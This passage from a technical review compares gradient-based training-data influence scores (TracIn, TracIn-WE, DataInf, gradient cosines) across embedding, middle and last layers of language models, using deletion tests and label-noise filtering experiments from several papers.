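Yeh and colleagues ran deletion tests on three datasets. For toxic comments and for AG News, a collection of news articles, they fine-tuned a model they call BERT-small on 50,000 training examples. Its accuracy was 96% on the comments and 90% on the news. They then drew 40 test comments, half of them toxic, and 100 test articles, 25 from each of the four news categories. For each test example and each scoring method, they removed between 10 and 100 proponents in ten steps and retrained the model ten times at each step. They report the change in the probability of the true class, averaged over all the steps, so −0.100 means an average fall of 10 percentage points. They did the same with opponents, whose removal should raise the probability.

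The third dataset was MNLI, with 433,000 sentence pairs for natural language inference. They used BERT-base and 30 test pairs, and removed from 20 to 5,000 examples in eleven steps. They also repeated the toxicity experiment with RoBERTa, a later model similar to BERT. By their count, the toxicity experiment alone took 48,000 training runs of 10 to 20 minutes each on one graphics processor, which probably explains why they used so few test examples.

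| Data and model | Removed examples | Last-layer TracIn | TracIn-WE | Top-10 version | TF-IDF control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, BERT-small | proponents | −0.013 | −0.100 | −0.099 | −0.067 |
| | opponents | 0.023 | 0.149 | 0.151 | 0.063 |
| AG News, BERT-small | proponents | −0.021 | −0.166 | −0.174 | −0.090 |
| | opponents | 0.028 | 0.130 | 0.131 | 0.072 |
| MNLI, BERT-base | proponents | 0.006 | not run | −0.198 | −0.004 |
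| | opponents | 0.026 | not run | 0.169 | 0.005 |
| Toxicity, RoBERTa | proponents | 0.001 | −0.030 | −0.038 | −0.001 |
| | opponents | 0.003 | 0.033 | 0.030 | 0.006 |

On the first two datasets, the advantage of TracIn-WE is far too large to be noise. For toxicity proponents, the difference is 0.087, with standard deviations of 0.003 and 0.004. Keeping only ten positions does not worsen the results. Influence functions and representer points, also computed at the last layer, did about as badly as TracIn did there, so the poor results are not specific to TracIn. Both scored −0.008 for toxicity proponents.

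The MNLI figures are also large, but they aren't directly comparable with the others because Yeh and colleagues removed many more examples. They note that removing 60 examples ranked using a variant of TracIn-WE affected the test pairs more than removing 5,000 ranked using the last layer.

The effect for RoBERTa is much smaller. For proponents, TracIn-WE and last-layer TracIn differ by 0.031, and their scores have standard deviations of 0.015 and 0.014. If the two errors are independent, the difference is about one and a half times its standard deviation. For opponents the ratio is about one, and last-layer influence functions scored 0.023, not far below TracIn-WE's 0.033. The averages favour TracIn-WE for both proponents and opponents, but the evidence is too weak to support Yeh and colleagues' claim that it "significantly" outperforms the other methods on this model.

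The model that produced the clearest results is also unusually small. For BERT-small, Yeh and colleagues link to Google's *bert_uncased_L-2_H-128_A-2* checkpoint, which has two layers and a width of 128. The network in MathWorks' *Text Analytics Toolbox Model for BERT-Tiny Network* is the same size, and its 17.5-megabyte file corresponds to about 4.4 million weights. With BERT's vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens, nearly nine-tenths of those weights are in the embedding layer, compared with about a fifth for BERT-base. It is less surprising that embedding gradients reveal what such a model learned, since most of its weights are in that layer and the error signal passes back through only two layers to reach it.

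The MNLI experiment is therefore the most important of the four, because it shows a large effect in a standard model. The effect nearly disappears in RoBERTa, which is also a standard model. The two experiments differ in the model, the task and the number of removed examples, so we can't tell which of these explains the gap.

The choice of optimizer may also have helped. For toxicity and AG News, Yeh and colleagues used stochastic gradient descent with momentum, which fits the assumptions of TracIn's derivation better than Adam does.

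### How much word overlap achieves alone

The last column of the table is a control to check whether TracIn-WE succeeds merely by finding texts with the same words. Yeh and colleagues took the last-layer score, kept the agreement of the residuals, and replaced the similarity of the hidden states with TF-IDF similarity, a measure from information retrieval that counts shared words and gives more weight to rare ones.

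With BERT-small models, this crude score beats every last-layer method on both toxicity and AG News. On toxicity, it closes about 60% of the gap between last-layer TracIn and TracIn-WE for proponents and about 30% for opponents. On AG News, it closes a little under half of the gap for both. So a good part of the improvement comes from word overlap.

Such scores may do well in deletion tests because they concentrate the deletions on a few words. Suppose that 80 of the 50,000 training comments contain "lazy". Deleting the comments ranked highest by shared words can remove nearly all 80, so the retrained model learns little about the word. Scores that spread the same number of deletions over many words would leave most of each word's examples in place. This isn't a flaw in the test, since the model did learn about "lazy" from those 80 comments. But it suggests that the advantage should be greatest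 for tasks in which a few rare words decide the class.

On MNLI, by contrast, the TF-IDF control for word overlap scored near zero (−0.004 and 0.005), no better than the last layer. Yeh and colleagues suggest that shared words matter little for this task because a single negation can reverse the label. The large effect of TracIn-WE on the same data must therefore come from the error signals, which is the best evidence that the method does more than match words. However, the error signals carry both a word's context and its importance for the prediction, and TF-IDF similarity lacks both, so this control can't separate their effects.

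Yeh and colleagues also examined the last layer's failures. Of the 100 training comments with the highest last-layer scores for a toxicity test comment, an average of 49 were also among the 100 with the largest residuals, while only 22 were among the 100 whose hidden states were most similar to the test comment's. One training comment was among the top 20 proponents or opponents for 39 of 40 test comments. They hypothesize that the last hidden states are too reduced to provide a meaningful similarity between sentences, and argue that gradients cancel one another more in late layers.

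These overlaps suggest that some of the gap between the layers may come from gradient length. A last-layer gradient cosine would correct for length, but Yeh and colleagues didn't include one in their deletion tests. Long gradients are less of a problem for TracIn-WE, because a word in a training comment adds nothing to the score if the test comment lacks that word, even when the training comment is badly misclassified.

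### Using the words to repair a model

Because TracIn-WE is a sum over words, it can also identify which part of a training example to change. Yeh and colleagues tried this on the 40 low-confidence mistakes mentioned earlier. When they removed the top 50 opponents according to the top-10 version of TracIn-WE, the retrained model classified the comment correctly 73% of the time, compared with 33% for last-layer influence functions and about 30% for retraining alone.

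They then kept the training comments but, in each of the top 200 opponents, replaced the word that had the most negative contribution with a blank padding token. This corrected 70% of the mistakes. For the last-layer method, they chose the word by its gradient, which corrected 30%, the same as with no change. Neither repair lowered the model's overall accuracy by more than 0.02%. For an engineer who wants to fix a wrong prediction, this is stronger evidence than the deletion averages because it shows that the words TracIn-WE identifies matter to the mistake.

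Word-embedding gradients also make it easier to see why an example is on the list. One AG News test article, labelled "sports", reports the United Arab Emirates' first Olympic medal. The last layer's top two proponents are a story about the football manager Arsène Wenger's dispute with the sport's governing body and one about the basketball player Shaquille O'Neal's private life. They share little with the medal story except the label. The top two proponents under TracIn-WE both contain "olympic", and so do the top two opponents. One of those opponents reports Kelly Holmes's gold medal in the 800 metres under the label "world", which looks like a labelling error. But one of the proponents is about Greece's spending on security for the Games, so even a rare shared word may connect articles on different subjects.

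Yeh and colleagues used the same idea to search for labelling errors in bulk. They trained 20 models on AG News, collected the training articles that the models often misclassified, and grouped those with similar embedding gradients. This gave 31 groups of at least three articles. In one, reports on the Ryder Cup, a golf competition, were borderline between "world" and "sport" and were linked by the words "ryder" and "cup". Two other groups contained 12 and 10 near-copies of the same sentence about companies' software spending, which had caused inconsistent labels or predictions. A person could fix each group with one rule, though Yeh and colleagues left that for later work.

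### Texts that share no words

Yeh and colleagues argue that TracIn-WE can relate two texts that make the same point in different words. All texts share the start and end markers, and the gradients for these markers can reflect what a text means because they too are backpropagated through the whole network. As an illustration, they rewrote their sentence pairs to share as few words as possible. The pair about the annoying man and a pair that reads "She thinks reading is pretty boring" and "She doesn't love to read" had a similarity of 1.15 for the markers alone. With the pair about the child pianist, the similarity was −0.05.

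On ordinary data, the two markers alone aren't enough. A version of TracIn-WE that used only them did no better than the last layer in the deletion tests, and for toxicity proponents the probability moved 0.016 in the wrong direction. Yeh and colleagues therefore ran a separate experiment on toxic comments. For each test comment, they considered only the 5,000 of 50,000 training comments least similar to it by TF-IDF, and they froze the word embeddings during training.

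| Score | Proponents removed | Opponents removed |
|---|---|---|
| Last-layer TracIn | −0.006 | 0.010 |
| Last-layer influence functions | −0.009 | 0.008 |
| TracIn-WE | −0.018 | 0.026 |
| TracIn-WE, start and end markers only | −0.008 | 0.015 |
| TracIn-WE without common tokens | 0.003 | 0.001 |

All the effects are small, as expected for such dissimilar comments, but TracIn-WE still has the largest. Its effect disappears without the markers and other frequent tokens, and falls by about half with the markers alone. The rest seems to come from stop words and punctuation. So these tokens, which looked like clutter in the opening case, carry some useful information when the texts share nothing else. However, a reader can't learn much from an explanation based on punctuation.

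To get around this, Yeh and colleagues tried a variant that also matches synonyms. It treats two words as synonyms if the cosine similarity of their embeddings exceeds 0.7, and pairs each word with at most one word in the other text. Its deletion-test results were close to those of plain TracIn-WE, so synonym matching doesn't find more influential examples, though it may make explanations easier to read.

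Freezing the embeddings is important. When Yeh and colleagues let the embeddings train as usual, every score failed. Removing proponents raised the probability of the true class very slightly, and removing opponents lowered it. Their explanation is that two words with the same initial embedding drift apart if training adjusts only one of them. With frozen embeddings, anything the model learns about one word also applies to the other.

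But training doesn't update frozen embeddings, so they contribute nothing to TracIn. In this experiment, TracIn-WE therefore measures only how similar two texts are, based on how the trained layers above the embeddings respond to each one.

For a model whose embeddings are trained, all the scores may have failed because comments without shared words have no real effect on each other, in which case TracIn-WE's near-zero scores for them are correct. Alternatively, these comments may have an effect that none of the scores detects. Removing at most 100 comments from the 5,000 least similar ones, in a two-layer model, is too weak a test to show which explanation is right.

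## The case for gradients from the middle layers

A middle layer might avoid the problems at both ends of a network. At the embedding layer, "lazy" and "idle" have nothing in common, and by the last layer, a model may already have reduced an insult and a threat to the same number. In a middle layer, two texts that make the same point in different words can have similar activations, while an insult and a threat may still differ.

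This argument only gives a reason to examine the middle layers. Most of the evidence comes from Vitel and Chhabra, who conclude in their abstract that middle attention layers are better estimators of influence than the embeddings. (Attention lets each position in a text draw information from other positions.) In their tables, however, the best layers often lie in the first half of the network, and for one model they lie near the end.

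### Flipping labels and filtering them out

Vitel and Chhabra used a noise filtering test on eight tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding problems. The tasks include judging whether one sentence follows from another or paraphrases it, whether a film review is positive, and whether a sentence is grammatical. They used two classes for every task, for example by dropping the contradictions from MNLI.

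For each task they drew up to 4,500 training examples, 500 validation examples and 500 test examples, and flipped 20% of the training labels at random. They fine-tuned a model for ten passes through the data and kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. Next they scored every training example against every validation example and averaged each training example's scores. A low average means that training on the example mostly made correct predictions less likely, as expected of a wrong label. They removed the lowest-scored 30%, retrained from the original model and recorded the best test accuracy. They repeated the whole procedure ten times with different random selections of data.

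Of the 4,500 examples, 900 are mislabeled, and the filter removes 1,350. With a perfect score, the filter would remove all 900 mislabeled examples and 450 correctly labeled ones, which Vitel and Chhabra use as their upper bound. Their lower bound is removing 30% of the examples at random, which leaves about 20% of the remaining labels wrong.

The four models were RoBERTa-Large with 24 attention layers, Llama-3.2 1B with 16, Qwen-2.5 1.5B with 28 and Mistral 7B with 32. Vitel and Chhabra divided each into the word embeddings, four equal groups of attention layers, and the classification head. In Mistral, for instance, the groups are layers 0–7, 8–15, 16–23 and 24–31.

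### What LoRA changes about the gradients

Fine-tuning all the weights of a large model takes a lot of memory, so Vitel and Chhabra used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added alongside them. A frozen matrix $W$ turns an input $a$ into $Wa$. LoRA adds $B(Aa)$ to this output, where $A$ reduces the input to a few numbers and $B$ expands these to the size of the output. If $W$ has 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, and $A$ reduces the input to eight numbers, $A$ and $B$ together hold 65,536 weights, compared with 16.8 million in $W$. $A$ starts with random values and $B$ with zeros, so the model initially behaves as it did before LoRA was added.

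Vitel and Chhabra added these matrices to the query and value projections in every attention layer. The query projection helps determine which positions each position draws information from, and the value projection determines what information a position passes on. This left RoBERTa-Large with 1.5 million trainable weights out of 355 million.

The product identity still holds, but each small matrix gives a partial view. For a single position, the gradient similarities are:

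$$B:\ (d\cdot d')\,(Aa\cdot Aa')\qquad\qquad A:\ (B^\top d\cdot B^\top d')\,(a\cdot a')$$

Similarity between gradients of $B$ depends on the full error signals and the compressed inputs, while similarity between gradients of $A$ depends on the compressed error signals and the full inputs. Across the models, gradients of the $B$ matrices on the value projections identified the most flipped labels, and Vitel and Chhabra recommend using them. One possible reason is that the gradient of $A$ passes through $B$. That gradient starts at zero and afterwards reflects only the directions that $B$ has learned.

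Vitel and Chhabra also kept the embeddings frozen, although they still computed gradients for them, so an embedding score in this experiment can only measure how similar examples are. Yeh and colleagues trained the embeddings in their main deletion tests, so Vitel and Chhabra did not test TracIn-WE under the conditions in which it had done well.

### DataInf

Besides TracIn and the gradient cosine, Vitel and Chhabra used DataInf, which Kwon, Wu and colleagues introduced in 2024. It approximates influence functions without inverting a large Hessian. The first step is to replace a layer's Hessian with the average of $g_i g_i^\top$ over the training gradients $g_i$, plus a small constant λ times the identity matrix. Inverting this average is still expensive, so DataInf inverts the matrix for each training example separately and averages the inverses. Each of those has a simple closed form, and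 the score for a training gradient $g$ and a test gradient $g'$ becomes:

$$\frac{1}{\lambda}\left[g\cdot g'-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{(g'\cdot g_i)(g_i\cdot g)}{\lambda+\|g_i\|^2}\right]$$

(Vitel and Chhabra print the sum without its denominator. That is probably a slip, because the two terms in the brackets would then scale differently with the size of the gradients.)

The first term is TracIn's dot product. The second reduces the score if the training and test gradients share a direction that is common among the training examples. Suppose three of four training gradients are (1, 0), the fourth is (0, 1), the test gradient is (1, 1) and λ is 1. TracIn gives all four a score of 1. DataInf gives the three common gradients 1 − 0.375 = 0.625 and the rare one 1 − 0.125 = 0.875.

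The correction requires dot products between all pairs of training examples, about 20 million pairs for 4,500 examples. This is manageable for the small LoRA matrices, but Vitel and Chhabra considered it infeasible for the embeddings, so they have no DataInf result for the layer their title refers to.

### Results with averaged scores

Vitel and Chhabra rank the layers by win rate, the share of head-to-head comparisons in which filtering with one layer led to higher test accuracy than filtering with a rival, on the same task and with the same random seed. These are the win rates from their layer ranking:

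| Model | Score | Embeddings | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large | DataInf | – | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| | TracIn | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.17 |
| | Cosine | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.15 |
| Llama-3.2 1B | DataInf | – | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| | TracIn | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
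| | Cosine | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | DataInf | – | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| | TracIn | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| | Cosine | 0.19 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Mistral 7B | DataInf | – | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| | TracIn | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| | Cosine | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.09 |

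A win rate depends on the alternatives being compared, so comparisons within a row are safest. For DataInf on Mistral's layers 8–15, Vitel and Chhabra report a win rate of 0.60 here, 0.71 in their text, and 0.63 in a table that includes other ways of combining the scores.

The clearest pattern is that the head comes last or ties for last in 11 of the 12 rows. Vitel and Chhabra agree with Yeh and colleagues that the head performs poorly.

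The rows show less clearly which layers are best. A group from the middle half of the network (group 2 or 3) does best in five rows and ties with group 1 in three. Group 1 does best in two rows, both for Mistral. In the other two rows, both for RoBERTa, DataInf does best on the last group and TracIn on the embeddings. "Early to middle" would describe the three newer models better than "middle", and neither phrase fits RoBERTa. In their conference slides of March 2026, Vitel and Chhabra still conclude that middle attention layers do better than both the embeddings and the head.

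The embeddings also do better than this conclusion suggests with TracIn-WE. The better of its plain and top-10 forms has win rates of 0.49 on RoBERTa, 0.56 on Llama, 0.51 on Qwen and 0.58 on Mistral, compared with 0.50, 0.54, 0.57 and 0.61 for the best attention group on each model under TracIn. With the gradient cosine, the embeddings are far behind the best group on Qwen but almost level with it on Mistral.

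Vitel and Chhabra report accuracies as well as win rates, which don't show how large the differences in accuracy are. The table below gives the accuracies for Mistral in percent, with the average over all eight tasks in the last column.

| What the filter removed | QNLI (question answering) | RTE (entailment) | SST-2 (sentiment) | CoLA (grammar) | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All wrong labels, plus 10% at random | 87.1 | 69.0 | 93.8 | 83.4 | 81.9 |
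| Lowest by DataInf, layers 8–15 | 82.5 | 66.2 | 82.1 | 76.6 | 75.7 |
| Lowest by TracIn, layers 0–7 | 80.4 | 63.8 | 82.0 | 77.7 | 75.2 |
| Lowest by TracIn-WE, top 10 | 79.7 | 62.5 | 82.1 | 78.9 | 75.1 |
| 30% at random | 76.9 | 60.5 | 80.8 | 77.9 | 73.6 |
| Lowest by TracIn, head | 71.0 | 61.1 | 74.1 | 75.3 | 70.2 |

The best averaged score closes only about a quarter of the gap between random and perfect filtering. Its lead over TracIn-WE is 0.6 points, much less than TracIn-WE's lead of almost five points over the head. Vitel and Chhabra report a p-value of about $10^{-142}$ for the difference between the configurations on Mistral. But this is only evidence that the configurations don't all perform equally well, and the failure of the late layers could explain it.

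The benefit of the middle layers also depends on the task. DataInf on layers 8–15 gains more than five points over random removal on QNLI and RTE, where the model has to relate two sentences. On CoLA it does worse than random removal, and only TracIn on the embeddings does better than random, by about one point. Single words and endings often decide whether a sentence is grammatical, which may be why the embeddings help there.

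Filtering with the head is worse than removing examples at random, so its scores must be actively misleading. Averaging over the validation set may explain this. Suppose the last hidden states are all fairly similar and the model slightly overestimates one class, say "positive", on the validation examples. The average validation gradient then points towards lowering the probability of the positive class. A positive review mislabelled as negative has a gradient in the same direction, so it gets a high score and stays in the training set. A negative review mislabelled as positive has a gradient in the opposite direction, so the filter removes it. The average would therefore catch only one of the two kinds of error. Vitel and Chhabra's histograms fit this account, because TracIn often places many flipped labels at both ends of the ranking. Their Mistral results fit it too, because the head rises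 to joint first place when scores are combined by voting across validation examples instead of averaging.

### The failure on Llama

On Llama, averaged scores did not beat random removal at any layer. DataInf on layers 4–7 came closest, with a win rate of 0.63 against 0.64 for random removal in the full table of results. Its average accuracy over the eight tasks was 75.8%, compared with 76.3% for random removal and 82.2% for the upper bound. It beat random removal on RTE, with 63.0% accuracy against 56.3%, but was two to three points worse on each of CoLA, QQP (paraphrases) and STS-B (sentence similarity).

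The early and middle groups still rank above the late ones on Llama, but this ranking is of little use because deleting examples at random works as well as using those groups.

Vitel and Chhabra found that many of Llama's flipped labels had high scores, and they suspect that the model's smaller number of layers caused this. This explanation is weak because Llama, the only 16-layer model in the study, also differs from the others in architecture, pretraining and learning rate. Yeh and colleagues also got their clearest results from a model with only two layers, although they used a different test.

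In an appendix, Vitel and Chhabra try to improve the method by using only the value projection's $B$ matrix in layer 8 or 9, which had detected the most flipped labels. With averaging across validation examples, the scores still did not beat random removal. With voting, the gradient cosine did, with p-values of 0.0072 and 0.0085. But the comparison included 18 combinations of layer, score and way of combining, so p-values of this size aren't strong evidence. Finding these two layers also requires knowing which labels are wrong, and both layers belong to group 3, whereas groups 1 and 2 rank highest for Llama.

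### Text generation

Classification with flipped labels is a narrow setting, so Vitel and Chhabra ran a second experiment on Qwen and Mistral, using three sets of instructions for text generators. One set covers grammar, and the other two cover mathematics, one with written reasoning and one without. Each set contains several categories of instruction, and a good score should rank training examples from the test example's category above the rest.

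The earliest layers did worst, and performance usually fell again in the last few. The best layers varied with the model, dataset and score, but were generally around 20 to 24. Vitel and Chhabra take this as confirmation of their main result. It does confirm that the first layers aren't always best, but the best layers here are much later in the network than in that result. In Qwen, which has 28 layers, layers 20–24 fall mostly in the last quarter. In Mistral, they span parts of groups 3 and 4, which had some of the lowest win rates in the noise filtering test. Taken together, the two results make "the middle" cover most of the network, which is too broad to help someone choose a layer. Vitel and Chhabra changed both the task and the measure of success, so we can't tell which change shifted the best layers.

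### Other evidence on where influence lies

The idea that middle layers capture more abstract similarities is older than this dispute. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse, Bae and colleagues estimated influence in models with up to 52 billion weights. They found that influence was, on average, spread about evenly across the layers, but that the middle layers reflected more abstract patterns while the lower and upper layers stayed closer to the particular tokens. This supports using the middle layers to find examples that are alike in meaning, but it doesn't show that most of the influence lies there. Grosse and colleagues studied the MLP weights, which process each position separately, whereas Vitel and Chhabra studied attention weights.

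*LayerIF* (Askari, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) applied influence functions to one layer at a time in Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. It added up the positive scores of the training examples for each layer and treated a high total as a sign that the layer was still poorly trained for the task. The pattern of totals across layers differed between datasets. *LayerIF* used these totals to decide how many extra LoRA modules to give each layer. On Mistral, this gave an average accuracy of 82.3% over five tasks, compared with 81.0% for the best fixed allocation.

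So the data affect where influence is large, even within one model. The choice of score matters too. When Askari and colleagues replaced DataInf with TracIn, the rank correlation between the two allocations ranged from −0.69 to 0.44 across the five tasks and averaged near zero. They conclude that TracIn misses meaningful information about layers. The low correlations show only that the two scores disagree, although the gain in accuracy is some evidence for DataInf. The study isn't fully independent, since Chhabra co-wrote both papers. It also measures the total size of the influence in a layer, and a layer with a large total may not rank the training examples well.

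Work on choosing training data gives more direct support for a middle layer. In *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution*, Gu, Pang and Shen (2026) noticed that small changes in the wording or formatting of a validation example can change which training examples a gradient score selects. They looked for a layer with large gradients that stay stable under such changes. For each layer, they computed the average gradient length μ and the variation σ between reworded versions of the same example. They then standardized both across layers and chose the layer with the highest μ − 0.7σ.

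The chosen layer was always near the middle, between 12 and 16 of 32 in LLaMA-2-7B and between 18 and 23 of 36 in Qwen3-4B. Gu and colleagues selected the top 5% of the training data once for each of five differently worded versions of the validation set. With gradients from the chosen layer alone, the selections overlapped by an average of 56% on LLaMA-2 and 47% on Qwen3. The overlap was 49% and 36% with TracIn on all layers, and 48% and 40% with LESS, another all-layer gradient method. Models trained on the chosen layer's selections were also slightly more accurate on average.

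Gu and colleagues chose the layer partly for its stability, so a higher overlap is not surprising. The gain in accuracy is more informative because accuracy was not part of the criterion. However, they compared the middle layer with all the layers together, not with the embeddings or the last layer. Averaging the scores of the three or five best layers improved accuracy by at most 0.22 points over the single layer.

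## The case for using every layer, and how to combine the layers' scores

The main argument for using every layer is that a training step usually changes all of a network's layers at once, so a score from one layer covers only part of what the step did. But the layers' contributions can differ greatly in size, so a plain sum may still reflect a single layer.

### Every layer contributes to the effect of a step

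TracIn rests on a first-order approximation that covers all the weights at once. If $g_l$ and $g'_l$ are the training and test examples' gradients in layer $l$, a training step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the loss on the test example $z'$ by about

$$\Delta\ell(z')\approx-\eta\sum_l g_l\cdot g'_l$$

The sum has a term for every layer that the step changes. These terms can be positive or negative, so leaving out layers can give the sum the wrong sign.

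In the toy toxicity classifier, the last layer gave the insult comment and the threat comment the same score, 0.13. Adding the lower layer's scores of 0.06 and 0 gives all-layer scores of 0.19 and 0.13. With a learning rate of 0.1, the all-layer scores predict that a training step on the insult comment lowers the test loss by 0.019 and a step on the threat comment lowers it by 0.013. The last layer's scores alone predict 0.013 for both. The exact decreases are 0.018 and 0.012.

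Vitel and Chhabra found that the layers of their models don't all rank training examples alike. Scores from neighbouring layers agreed well, and the layers fell into an early, a middle and a late group, but the correlations between the groups were weak. Using only some of the layers can therefore change which examples rank highest.

### Similarity as the effect of one input on another

Charpiat, Girard and colleagues (2021), in *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective*, defined similarity by the effect of a training step. They had trained a network to align maps of buildings with satellite photographs, using training maps that were themselves badly aligned. They used the network to realign those maps and trained it again, for three rounds in all. The median error fell from 18 pixels to 3.5, far below the error in the training data.

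They attribute this to the network averaging over labels. If the same photograph appeared several times with different random errors in its map, the network's best prediction would be the average, in which the errors partly cancel. Real data contain similar photographs more often than copies, so the benefit depends on how many photographs the network treats as similar. To count them, Charpiat and colleagues needed to measure how similar two photographs are to the network.

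Take a network with a single output $f$. To raise the output for input $x$ by a small amount $\varepsilon$, one can move the weights along the gradient $\nabla f(x)$. The output for another input $x'$ then changes by $\varepsilon$ times

$$k(x,x')=\frac{\nabla f(x)\cdot\nabla f(x')}{\|\nabla f(x)\|^2}$$

If this number is large, changing the output for $x$ also changes the output for $x'$, so the network can't easily distinguish the two inputs. If it is near zero, the network can learn about one input without affecting its output for the other.

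The measure is not symmetric. Suppose the gradients of two inputs are (1, 0) and (2, 2). Raising the first output by 0.1 raises the second by 0.2, but raising the second by 0.1 raises the first by only 0.025. Charpiat and colleagues therefore also propose two symmetric versions: the dot product of the gradients (2 here) and their cosine (0.71).

All of these use every weight in the network, and Charpiat and colleagues count this as an advantage. Researchers often compare images by their activations in one intermediate layer of a standard network. Charpiat and colleagues object that the choice of layer is arbitrary and that, if one combines several layers, the weights given to each are arbitrary too. In their measure, the weights follow from the network itself. By the product identity, the dot product is a sum over all the activations $a_i$ in the network:

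$$\nabla f(x)\cdot\nabla f(x')=\sum_i\lambda_i\,a_i\,a'_i,\qquad \lambda_i=\sum_{j}d_j\,d'_j$$

where $j$ runs over the neurons that use activation $i$, and $d_j$ and $d'_j$ measure how strongly neuron $j$ affects the output for each input. An activation that makes no difference to the output gets no weight, whatever layer it is in.

They also prove that if two inputs have the same full gradient, then every activation that matters to the output is the same for both. Inputs with the same last hidden state can differ in these activations, as the insult and threat comments show. But the proof covers only networks that use each weight once. A convolutional network applies the same weights all over an image and its gradient sums the contributions from every location, so two images can have the same gradient but different activations at some locations. The same should hold for a language model,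 which applies its weights at every position in a text.

Unlike TracIn, this measure uses the gradient of the output rather than the gradient of the loss. Charpiat and colleagues use the output gradient because, once a network has fitted noisy labels as well as it can, most of the remaining error is noise, so the loss gradients point in random directions. The choice matters less with a single output, because the loss gradient is then the output gradient multiplied by one number, and the two cosines can differ only in sign. With ten outputs, comparing two inputs gives a 10 × 10 matrix, which Charpiat and colleagues normalize and reduce to the average of its diagonal.

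*On the Interpretability of Regularisation for Neural Networks Through Model Gradient Similarity* (2022) applies the same idea outside explanation. It links the dot product of output gradients to generalization, arguing that a model with similar gradients has to learn its data in groups.

*Neural Random Projection* (2020) agrees that including all activations in the measure removes the need to pick a hidden layer, but notes that the vectors become very long. They have one entry per weight for each output, which would be 220 million numbers per comment for BERT-base with two classes. The paper therefore looks for a shorter representation that needs only a forward pass.

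The supposedly natural weights are also a problem in principle, because they depend on how one writes the network down. Multiplying the toy classifier's two lower weights by 10 and dividing the last layer's weights by 10 leaves every prediction unchanged. But it makes the hidden values ten times as large and the error signals below them a tenth as large, so the last layer's contribution rises from 0.13 to 12.8 while the lower layer's falls from 0.06 to 0.0006. The insult and threat comments, which had all-layer scores of 0.19 and 0.13, are now practically tied.

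The new scores correctly predict the effect of the next small training step, since gradient descent would change the rescaled model almost entirely through its last layer. But they are an unsatisfactory measure of which inputs the model treats as alike, because two models that make the same predictions on every comment can produce different scores. Charpiat and colleagues acknowledge that removing this dependence on how the weights are written would require natural gradients.

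### Long gradients outrank similar ones

The main practical objection to summing over all weights is that large gradients dominate the result. Hanawa and colleagues worked out a condition under which this happens between training examples. Let $g'$ be the test example's gradient, and let $g_1$ and $g_2$ be those of two training examples. The second example gets the higher dot product whenever

$$\|g_2\|\cos(g',g_2)>\|g_1\|$$

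The condition doesn't depend on the direction of $g_1$. Even if $g_1$ points the same way as the test gradient, their dot product is at most $\|g'\|\,\|g_1\|$, and the second example's dot product exceeds that. For instance, suppose the test gradient has length 1, and the first training gradient has the same length and direction. The second has length 30 and is almost perpendicular to the test gradient, with a cosine of 0.05. The dot products are 1 and 1.5, so the nearly unrelated example gets the higher score.

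This happened in practice when Hanawa and colleagues compared full gradients in a small image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. Only a few training images had extremely long gradients, but the dot product selected images of this kind, often the same ones for test images of different classes. Influence functions had the same problem, as did the Fisher kernel, a similar score that replaces the Hessian with the Fisher information matrix. Each of these scores can be written as the dot product of two transformed gradients, so the condition applies to them too.

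The obvious fix is to replace the dot product with a cosine or a Euclidean distance. On this classifier, the Fisher kernel's top-ranked image had the right class for 20% of the test images with the dot product and 93% with the cosine. The same change raised influence functions only from 10% to 12%, about the rate expected from guessing among ten classes, so vector length can't be the only reason they fail. The cosine between plain gradients did best across these tests.

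Hanawa and colleagues also suggest that the entire gradient is essential to this success. The cosine of the residuals alone did about as well as chance at finding images of the same subclass, so the residuals are not enough. But a last-layer gradient contains more than the residuals, and Hanawa and colleagues didn't test whether it works as well as the full gradient.

### Large layers dominate in the same way

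The sum over layers has the same weakness, because each layer's term is a cosine multiplied by two lengths:

$$\sum_l\|g_l\|\,\|g'_l\|\cos(g_l,g'_l)$$

Suppose a network has two layers, and the gradients of a test example and two training examples, A and B, all have length 1 in the first layer and 10 in the last. A's gradient has a cosine of 0.1 with the test gradient in the first layer and 0.4 in the last. B's cosines are 0.8 and 0.2.

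| Score | Example A | Example B | Ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer, dot product | 0.1 | 0.8 | B |
| Last layer, dot product | 40 | 20 | A |
| Sum over both layers | 40.1 | 20.8 | A |
| Cosine of the joined gradients | 0.40 | 0.21 | A |
| Mean of the two layers' cosines | 0.25 | 0.50 | B |

The last layer determines which example has the larger sum, although B is far more similar in the first layer and only somewhat less similar in the last. Taking the cosine of the joined gradients doesn't change this, because it divides both sums by 101. It removes differences in gradient length between examples but not between layers. Two first-layer cosines can differ by at most 2, so the first layer can reverse the last layer's ranking only if the last-layer cosines are less than 0.02 apart.

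Whether this is a fault depends on the purpose. If training uses the same learning rate for both layers, a small step on A lowers the test loss about twice as much as a step on B, so the sum correctly ranks A first. The mean of the cosines doesn't predict these changes in loss. It weights both layers equally, which seems more reasonable for measuring similarity, but it would also give equal weight to a layer whose gradients are mostly noise.

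Other weightings fall between these two. Suppose both layers have the same number of weights. Adam divides each weight's step by the typical size of its past gradients, which would shrink the last layer's term about tenfold and make the totals 4.1 for A and 2.8 for B. For influence functions, approximating the Hessian by the average squared gradient in each layer would shrink the last layer's term a hundredfold and make the totals 0.5 for A and 1.0 for B. So two scores that use every layer and have a theory behind them can rank the same examples in opposite orders.

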